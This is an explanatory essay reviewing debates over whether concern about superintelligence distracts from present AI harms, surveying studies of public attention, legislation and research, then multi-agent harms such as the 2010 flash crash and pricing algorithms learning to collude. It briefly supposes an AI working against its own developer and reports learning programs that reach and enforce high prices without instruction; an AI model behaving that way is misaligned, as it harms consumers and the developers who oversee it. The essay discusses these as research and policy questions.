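Low spending on asteroid defence makes sense only because the probability of an impact is low. Richards and colleagues would be right about priorities if the chance of an AI catastrophe were similarly tiny, but wrong if it were 5%. Their appeal to limited attention gives no evidence of how high the chance is. They do offer one indirect argument that it is low. Researchers who really believed in the danger, they argue, would want to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centres, and most researchers want neither. But a researcher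 might take the danger seriously and still think, as Vinge did in 1993, that a ban would only ensure that someone else built superintelligence first.

The total amount of attention is also not fixed. Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, and some of them may go on to consider its less dramatic parts. Researchers can measure whether that has happened.

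### Influence over the agenda

Other critics think that talk of superintelligence benefits AI companies. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in the philosopher Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar*, 2024). According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors had two effects in mind. Countries race one another to build the technology, which brings companies money and eases the pressure on them, and a narrow group of executives and technologists decides which risks count.

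Several well-known critics of the industry agree. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the warnings as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, has made similar criticisms, as have Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*.

O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, developed the charge at length in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, also published in *Noema*, in December 2025. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". In his account, executives warn that AI could end humanity, then insist on building it because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. This makes them look like humanity's guardians and helps them justify raising a great deal of capital and facing very little interference. They forecast that human-level AI will arrive in five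 to twenty years, which is soon enough to justify enormous investment and late enough to put off accountability. Meanwhile, donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, fund research on superintelligence and encourage people to take jobs in government, and the funding draws young researchers to the subject.

O'Sullivan thinks the focus on superintelligence pushes aside people whom AI already harms. He describes Amazon warehouse staff whose handheld devices plan their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and moderators, mostly in the Global South, who suffer trauma from viewing abusive material so that AI can learn to filter it. The AI Now Institute makes a related complaint in a 2025 report, but extends it to "technically framed bias", which it considers another high-profile topic with little connection to people's material lives. A government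 that shifted its focus from superintelligence to bias audits would therefore not satisfy the institute.

One of O'Sullivan's examples seems to count partly against his argument. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Altman got his job back. O'Sullivan concludes that companies stop talking about existential risk when it conflicts with profit. That's plausible, but if they can stop so easily, such talk may have little effect, and commercial pressure would probably distort policy in much the same way without it.

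A focus on superintelligence can distort policy even when everyone acts in good faith. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that the urgency of controlling a superintelligence turns AI into a matter of national security. Decisions then move to bodies like the US National Security Council and the G7, where neither less powerful countries nor the civil society groups that know most about AI's effects on civil rights have a seat.

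O'Shaughnessy also gives an example of the agenda shifting in public. When Altman testified before Congress in 2023, he proposed licences for AI, but "not for what these models are capable of today". Both parties praised his frankness, while he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright, two issues that mattered a good deal to his company's profits.

Defenders of the single-agent picture can reply that a company's interest in a claim doesn't make it false. Swoboda and colleagues add that scaring people about your own product is a risky way to avoid regulation, and that tobacco and energy companies typically did the opposite. An opinion piece in ITWeb also cites tobacco, but to warn about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. The comparison supports either side, depending on whether one looks at what the companies say or at their access to policymakers.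 The evidence for access is better, since Altman did get a friendly hearing, whatever he privately believed.

### Rules that examine the wrong thing

Even if a government paid enough attention to every risk and stayed independent of AI companies, its rules could still fail to address most of the harm. O'Shaughnessy's main example is the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with leading AI developers in 2023, which covered only models more powerful than the best then in existence. The companies therefore promised very little about the reliability or economic effects of the products they were bringing to market, and many were laying off the "responsible AI" teams that worked on these issues.

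That objection is about which models a rule covers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the more basic objection that models are often the wrong target for rules. They set out their general view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

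A model asked to write an email from a bank can't tell whether it will be used for phishing, because a fraudulent email and an honest one may contain almost the same words. The model could judge better if it knew a lot about the user, but giving it that information would break the basic security rule that a program should have no more access than its job requires, and would create a new opportunity to steal personal data. The defences that work best take effect after the email is sent: filters that scan incoming mail, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that refuse unauthorised access, and training for the people who open the messages.

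Inspecting a model can also fail to reveal the risk of accidents. Epic, a medical software company, had a sepsis prediction tool that seemed highly accurate in internal validation. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why high-stakes fields are slow to adopt AI, but it also shows how much testing before release can miss.

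Of the complaints, this one is the most relevant to human-machine social systems, because inspecting trading programs one by one won't reveal a crash that arises from their interactions. Richards and colleagues similarly worry that if scientists had to fill in questionnaires about how their work might add to existential risk, they might spend less time asking whether their models reinforce social biases or whether others can reproduce their results.

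But some dangers do come from a single model. An AI that works against its own developer could do damage before the company releases it, and an email filter would not prevent that. This is why AI Futures Project wants alignment as well as outside controls. Governments can also both inspect models and regulate their use, just as countries crash-test cars and still have speed limits. The criticism applies to a policy only where inspecting models replaces rules about use. The White House commitments partly had this fault, but they were voluntary and only one of several measures.

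### Remedies that do harm

On the day of the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology points to a different danger, the people who control it. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related view, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. On this view, AI can threaten human survival only through some human failing, so we should work on human failings. They answer that people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter, and that the claim becomes empty if every conceivable disaster counts as a human failing. Those replies are fair, but if the people who control AI are a large part of the danger, a safety measure that leaves fewer people in control could still make things worse.

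Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology". By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of AI without such measures, not that its effects will be minor. They count electricity and the internet as normal too. Their main target is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, much as treaties do for nuclear weapons. In their view, this would leave the technology with a few companies and agencies. Everyone else would depend on the same handful of systems, so a single flaw could hurt them all at once. Society would lose resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI-related harm wherever it starts. Narayanan adds, in slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, that nonproliferation also makes shocks more sudden.

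In May 2026 the two responded to the journalist Derek Thompson in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary regulation. They point out that nuclear nonproliferation took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that governments could enforce it to some extent only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, because the core techniques are common knowledge and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government determined to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to keep adding restrictions on downloadable models, on paid access, and eventually on what researchers may publish. One breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat the effort, and a country that had relied on these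 restrictions would have few other defences.

They also recall that the US government restricted the export of encryption, proposed back doors for the police, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The courts and the executive eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping.

Restrictions on AI could concentrate power even if they leak within months, because they can keep out small companies and universities that obey the law while foreign governments get round them. O'Shaughnessy expects licensing to exclude such companies and universities. Even a delay of a few months may be worthwhile. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access could help in the short run. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a powerful model to selected organisations to secure their software, and Kapoor and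 Narayanan call the project important but insufficient.

AI Futures Project considers the criticism of nonproliferation a strawman. It knows of almost no safety group that wants to ban open-source AI and leave the big companies alone. Most proposals either restrict the companies and exempt open-source projects, or call for treaties under which the United States and China would both slow down. Such measures could reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. AI Futures Project also doubts that spreading a technology widely makes a society better at responding to trouble. For example, a government could cut off a terrorist group's money more easily if it had to deal with a few large banks rather than thousands of cryptocurrencies.

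Narayanan and Kapoor admit that encouraging open-source AI would build resilience if AI is a normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if it isn't. Their warning about remedies therefore depends on their forecast that AI is a normal technology, which the acceleration of 2026 has made less secure. They also acknowledge that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate competently, and that the US federal government has a poor record of this. Their argument is also narrower than its admirers sometimes suppose. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review recent work, notes that it does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes or the displacement of workers.

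### Testing the Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues have examined the complaint about distraction more carefully than anyone who makes it. They reconstruct it as follows.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: hype and investment increase; technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation; companies frame the debate around future risks; and politicians aim their bills at future AI.
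2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.
3. So it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.

For each effect they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the growing alarm. Executives are prominent in the debate because they are rich and powerful, as they are in other industries. Companies still react to present harms that threaten their brand. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's contracts stopped staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which a company that profits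 from alarm would be unlikely to do. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, although they accept that some distraction is possible. They conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. If the *Science* essay should be discounted a little because its writers work at Google, this conclusion should be discounted a little because of Uuk's job.

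The verdict of "unsupported" is reasonable, but it doesn't mean the claim is false. The counterexamples are a few companies, one governor and one president, and the president's case is ambiguous. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI as a sign that politicians still care about present harms, because it covers bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan cites the same order as a sign of distortion, because its strictest requirements apply to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Both descriptions are accurate. A government can mention many present harms in a law and still reserve its strictest obligations for future ones, so a list of the law's topics won't show which harms it regulates most strictly.

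Someone could accept the whole critique and still think that preparing for superintelligence produces bad rules, because the critique is about attention and influence and barely addresses the complaints about rules and remedies. A legislature with unlimited time could still inspect models and neglect how people use them, and one that worried more about every risk might adopt harmful restrictions sooner. Swoboda and colleagues grant that a concern with present harms might favour cleaning biased material out of training data, which could do nothing to prevent extinction. They also mention rules that would bind companies only once AI reaches some future level of ability, but they consider this a theoretical possibility that politicians have not taken up. The White House commitments come fairly close to such rules because they applied only to models beyond the existing frontier, although no law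 enforced them.

### How small a chance is worth studying?

*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), the best-known reply to the *Nature* editorial, first appeared the month after it, and Price later expanded the paper. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case the burden of proof falls on the side that could make the worse mistake, and Price thinks that with AI, this is the side that wants to dismiss the danger.

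Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals on its boosters fail. NASA officials said they were appalled by the advice, the launch went ahead, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the figure nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that might endanger everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard, at about one serious accident in ten million flights. He thinks *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be that sure.

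One worry is that this principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust those probabilities at all, because there is no record of similar events, as there is for car accidents, and no exact model, as there is for poker. But the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to base their warning on either. AI Futures Project adds that people take nuclear war seriously even though forecasters on Metaculus disagree widely about its likelihood. The middle half of their estimates for a war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%.

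Price's principle is a good reason to study catastrophic risk from AI, but it doesn't justify ridiculing people who do. It also doesn't show how much money this research should get. Richards and colleagues think some of the research is worthwhile, so they and Price agree that it should be done. The principle applies to remedies for AI risk too. A permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe under the broad definition, so if tight control over AI carried even a small chance of producing one, the principle would require governments to take that chance seriously.

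## Has concern about superintelligence crowded out other concerns?

Critics say that attention is limited, so people and institutions that worry more about existential risk from AI will worry less about the harms AI already causes. Researchers can test this claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, but in 2023 critics and their opponents mostly argued about it with hardly any data. Some data now exists, mostly about the public, the press and academic research, and the hypothesis holds up fairly poorly in those areas. There is much less evidence about governments, which were the critics' main concern.

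### What alarming headlines do to readers

The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not quietly choose new ones afterwards.

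One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead-in, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

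The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both studies that used that scale. If the distraction hypothesis were right, they should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows their effect on those ratings. The adjusted P is roughly the chance of seeing a difference that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

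| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one clearly distinguishable from zero. Perhaps reading that AI might end the world makes people more willing to believe that it can also do lesser damage. Even after reading the existential headlines, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

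The fall in rated impact in Study 2 should not be ignored, because its adjusted P of 0.051 is only just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Study 3 is better evidence because it had more participants, and each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its published figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible. The paper's title makes a slightly stronger claim than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi report only that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

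A bigger limitation is the rating scale. Respondents can give every danger a nine, because a high score for one doesn't reduce the points available for the others. The complaint about distraction concerns cases where time spent on one danger leaves less for the rest, as when a committee has one free afternoon. The experiments also showed people only five headlines, so they can't show what two years of such headlines would do.

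### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Before these experiments, the main evidence was an analysis by Grunewald (2023). Swoboda and colleagues relied partly on it when they judged the Distraction Argument largely unsupported. Grunewald works in AI governance and places himself closer to the existential risk camp. He examined how the other camp fared after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement put existential risk in the news.

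Google searches for most of the well-known critics and their organisations were as frequent afterwards as before, or more so. But the AI boom could have raised interest in everything related to AI, hiding a real distraction effect. Grunewald therefore used a simple causal model in which general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in another topic, such as copyright. Interest in existential risk may also affect interest in the other topic directly. If nothing else influences interest in both topics, one can estimate this direct effect by holding general interest in AI constant.

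For ten of the 14 topics he tried, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in the linguist Emily Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose with interest in existential risk. The clear negative effect was on copyright. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), interest in copyright fell by 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.44. Searches for "AI ethics" also fell, but only by about 0.1.

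The copyright result matters somewhat because AI companies could lose a lot of money over copyright. But searches for copyright rose considerably over the period, so at most the alarm slowed their growth. The model is also fragile, since a big copyright lawsuit in a week with no news about extinction would look like an effect of existential risk on copyright. With 14 topics, an occasional false positive is to be expected. Grunewald himself called this evidence weak.

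His other figures agree with the search data. Critics of the industry gained Twitter followers faster during and after the alarm. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of this money may reflect their views before the spring. He found one sign of crowding out, in the agenda of the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but gave it less weight than the evidence against it.

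Grunewald came to think the dispute was not very important, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. That seems only partly right, since two ministers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a new unit for catastrophic risk would take staff from the office that handles discrimination complaints.

### Newspapers

Editors have a limited number of reporters, so news coverage of one risk is more likely than a survey answer to come at the expense of another. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported some negative effect of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy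 violations and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of the articles, compared with about 13% each for privacy and discrimination.

These figures are approximate. Paywalls and dead links kept Allaham and colleagues from collecting about three quarters of the articles they wanted, and a language model classified the rest. When they checked 1,060 of its summaries, about 15% were in a clearly wrong category. The averages may also hide large differences, since *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that coverage of particular risks varies by country. More importantly, the global shares combine all three years, so existential risk could have had a small share overall and still have displaced coverage of another concern in June 2023.

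In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) tracked the Swedish debate over time by reading 74 opinion pieces about AI, published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. They classed 31 as mainly about short-term risk, 11 as mainly about long-term or hypothetical risk, and 32 as not mainly about risk. After the release of ChatGPT, short-term pieces increased faster than long-term ones, which is not what the distraction hypothesis would predict.

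Academics wrote most of the long-term pieces, and politicians wrote none. None of those academics was a computer scientist, and one mathematician wrote four of the pieces. In Sweden, at least, a few professors could make existential risk prominent without any politician taking it up in print. Bruinsma and colleagues studied only 74 opinion articles from one country, so their findings are weak evidence about other countries or about what ministries do.

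### Two fields that rarely work together

One concern might also crowd out the other in research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They use "safety" to mean work on controlling capable systems, including existential risk, and "ethics" to mean work on fairness, accountability and present harms. They then mapped which researchers had written papers together.

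They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Researchers in different communities were also harder to connect through chains of co-authors than chance would predict. A chain of five or fewer steps linked a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when the community labels were shuffled at random.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% with the field labels shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors. And by the study's own classification, about half of the authors with at least two papers had done work that touched on both subjects.

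Even if safety and ethics researchers never wrote papers together, that would not be evidence that one field had displaced the other. Heart specialists and cancer specialists seldom write papers together, and nobody concludes from this that cancer research has taken money from cardiology. Displacement means that one field is smaller than it would have been if the other had not grown, and co-authorship data can't show that. The closest evidence in the data is a count of 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. Safety doesn't seem to have deprived ethics of researchers, but the count can't show how large ethics would have been without the alarm about superintelligence.

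Separation between the fields might even protect the smaller concern. If hardly anyone moves between them, a surge of interest in superintelligence will mostly draw in newcomers. But the two groups may still apply to the same funder, and their lack of contact then makes it harder to notice if one is gaining at the other's expense.

### What moves people to act

Some people who fear existential risk think the public has barely taken it in. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

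Messages about present harms easily beat those about existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth. Unlike a rating scale, this method forces people to choose, so it comes closer to the competition critics have in mind.

However, the method measures which messages persuade people, not whether hearing one message weakens another. Three messages per theme is also very few. A single message about an AI therapist greatly lowered the average for mental health, and better-written messages about extinction might have persuaded more people. The authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, and they want governments to reduce catastrophic risk. Any bias from their jobs would probably favour the theme that lost.

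They also looked at Google searches up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked around the statement of May 2023 but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. So a present harm prompted people to look up regulation, although Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data is volatile and a poor guide to lasting concern.

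Their June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries suggests that public opinion matters even less to the question. Respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. When the public cares little about an issue, officials, experts and lobbyists have more say over what happens. Superintelligence could therefore distract a minister from other concerns even if it didn't distract voters.

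### Attention inside governments

A person can start worrying about extinction without worrying any less about deepfakes. This is harder for institutions, which have to divide limited resources among their concerns. If a regulator employs 20 people who understand machine learning and assigns eight of them to test models for dangerous abilities, it has 12 left to investigate hiring software. Opinion polls don't measure such trade-offs in staff, legislative time or research money.

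Freire, Nahon and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) and interpreted the survey experiments as counting against distraction in individuals. They left open whether concern about superintelligence diverts institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention. None of the studies discussed here tracks any of these over time, but two show which risks official documents discuss, which is at least closer to the question.

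*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports of 18 US state committees on AI, nearly all written after ChatGPT appeared. None discussed the risk that an AI might pursue goals of its own that conflict with human ones, while 11 (61%) mentioned discrimination or toxic content. Among the research papers used for comparison, 48% covered conflicting goals and 70% covered discrimination and toxicity. The committees' coverage was therefore much closer to the researchers' on the present harm of discrimination and toxicity than on the speculative risk of conflicting goals.

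The state committees' reports never mention superintelligence, so it can hardly have crowded out other concerns there. The committees did give present harms rather little space, but they focused on AI's benefits instead. Eleven of the 18 wanted to help their state's economy, and in nearly every sector they discussed benefits in more depth than risks. They mentioned no risks at all for agriculture. State committees are unlikely to be distracted by superintelligence anyway, since their members deal with schools, benefit offices and the police. A national security council would be a fairer test, but its deliberations are mostly secret.

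The MIT AI Risk Initiative covered far more documents, using a language model to rate how well roughly 1,000 laws, bills and other texts on AI, mostly US federal proposals, covered each of 24 kinds of risk. For good coverage, a document had to refer to a risk clearly and specifically and describe it in several sentences, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the same ratings. The best-covered risks were security weaknesses, failures of governance, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Risks from many AI systems interacting were among the least covered, along with the concentration of power and environmental harm.

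That partly supports Evans and colleagues' complaint that policy neglects what happens between systems, but it gives less support to their explanation. The risks that dominate the list are familiar ones like hacking and privacy, and a runaway superintelligence isn't among the top five. The Initiative suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is and whether existing law already has a place for it. Privacy has had statutes and regulators for decades, whereas few lawyers have handled a case in which many AI agents each behaved properly but together caused damage. If that is the reason for the neglect, it would continue even if people stopped talking about superintelligence.

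The ratings come with a warning that the language model tends to record coverage when a document only uses governance vocabulary. They also treat bills that never left committee much like enacted laws. Because they count words, they can't show which duties a law enforces.

### A study that could settle the question

A good test for crowding out in institutions would measure how they divide limited resources among the kinds of AI risk: the hours legislatures spend on hearings and debate, the staff regulators assign, and the money funders award. The records would need to begin well before 2023, and the people who sort them should not know which hypothesis is being tested.

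The study should measure total hours as well as shares, because a topic's share can fall while the time spent on it stays the same. Suppose a committee spends 40 hours on AI one year, all on present harms, and 60 hours the next, 20 of them on existential risk. The share for present harms drops from 100% to 67%, but the committee still spends 40 hours on them. If the total had stayed at 40 and existential risk had still taken 20, present harms would have lost 20 hours. The study should also record which other topics got less time, because the extra hours for AI may have come from housing or climate change.

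Finding the cause is harder, since ChatGPT made every AI topic more prominent at about the same time. Researchers would need to study institutions that took up existential risk for reasons unrelated to how much they cared about present harms. For example, one regulator might receive a legal duty to test frontier models while a similar regulator elsewhere does not. If both had put the same effort into discrimination cases before the change, and the first then fell behind, that would be evidence of distraction. If it kept pace because the new duty came with new money, concern about existential risk would not have crowded out other work, even in a case where critics most expect it to.

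An experiment could supplement the records. Researchers could randomly assign legislators' offices to be offered a briefing on existential risk, on present harms, or on a subject unrelated to AI, then count the offices' questions, amendments and bills on each topic over the following year. This would repeat Hoes and Gilardi's design with people who have to choose which issues to work on. Most offices do little on AI in any one year, so detecting a modest effect would require many offices, probably from several countries. The researchers should also decide in advance how large a drop in work on present harms would matter. Otherwise both camps could claim that a small, uncertain result supports them.

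## What goes wrong when many people and machines interact?

A group of people and machines can do serious harm even when every machine does what its owner wants. Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish three layers of effect: machines behave differently from people, people treat machines differently from other people, and each changes the other. Researchers have found examples of all three.

High-frequency trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Most of them react to the same public information in similar ways, so their trades move together more than human traders' do.

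How people treat machines can matter as much as what the machines do. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both are worse off if both cheat. Participants played repeatedly against a person or a bot, and the researchers sometimes lied about which it was. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing a bot.

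Machines can also change people's behaviour just by being there, sometimes for the better. In market experiments that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, human traders acted more rationally when trading algorithms were present, and price bubbles shrank.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day.

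In a joint report later that year, the two US market regulators traced the start of the crash to one large investor, whose program was selling 75,000 futures contracts, or bets on the future level of the share market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency programs bought many of the contracts. These programs rarely hold anything for long, so they soon sold the contracts on, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. This trading raised the volume, which made the first program sell faster. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

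No program in this account malfunctioned, and how fast the first one sold depended on the others in the market. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by amplifying the swings. On most days the same programs help the market by making trading cheaper and correcting mistaken prices.

The crash illustrates the mechanism well, but it is a poor model of a lasting catastrophe because a central exchange could halt trading for five seconds, and prices recovered the same afternoon. AI agents that interact across the open internet have no central exchange that can stop them all.

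### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Pricing software could do slower damage that is harder to notice. Suppose two sellers offer the same product. If both charge a high price, each earns 50 per period. If one undercuts the other, it earns 80 for one period, but the rival then cuts its price too, and each earns 20 per period from then on.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a seller values later profits. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit that arrives a period later. Keeping the high price is worth 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + …, or 50/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 80 + 20δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that the high price is at least as good when 50 ≥ 80 − 60δ, which is true when δ is at least 0.5.

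| Discount factor | Value of keeping the high price | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 260 |

Above 0.5, the threat of a price war is enough to keep either seller from undercutting the other, even though they have never spoken.

High prices are also easier to sustain when sellers notice price cuts quickly. If the rival took two periods to notice, the undercutter would earn 80 twice, and high prices would last only if δ were at least about 0.71. Software that watches competitors all day removes this delay, which Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, give as a reason why algorithms might make collusion easier. But high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). In the example, a seller with a discount factor of 0.3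 would undercut no matter how patient its rival was.

This arithmetic shows that high prices can last, but not that sellers will reach them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation. After each round, it moves the score for the price it charged towards the profit it made plus the discounted score of the best price in the next situation. Occasionally it tries a random price. The programs were given no information about the market, couldn't communicate, and weren't instructed to collude.

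Across 1,000 sessions per experiment, the programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. They also learned to punish price cuts. When one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial. The punishments are important evidence of collusion because programs can also set high prices simply by failing to learn. In an earlier study of firms that choose how much to produce, Waltman and Kaymak found that programs without memory, which can't punish, held back output even more than programs with memory.

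The experiment's main weakness is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their behavior stabilized. A shop that changed its price once an hour would take almost 23 years to complete 200,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues say that prices start to rise much earlier, but they treat the time scale as an open issue.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to the oil price and to the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test. Adopters may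 differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers relied on differences in how widely each brand had taken up the software.

Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, report that adoption raised margins by about 15%, but stations with no local competitor gained nothing. If the software had simply predicted demand better, those stations should have profited too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, to almost 40% above those in markets where none had. Adopters in these markets also became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no quicker to follow a price rise, a response that discourages undercutting.

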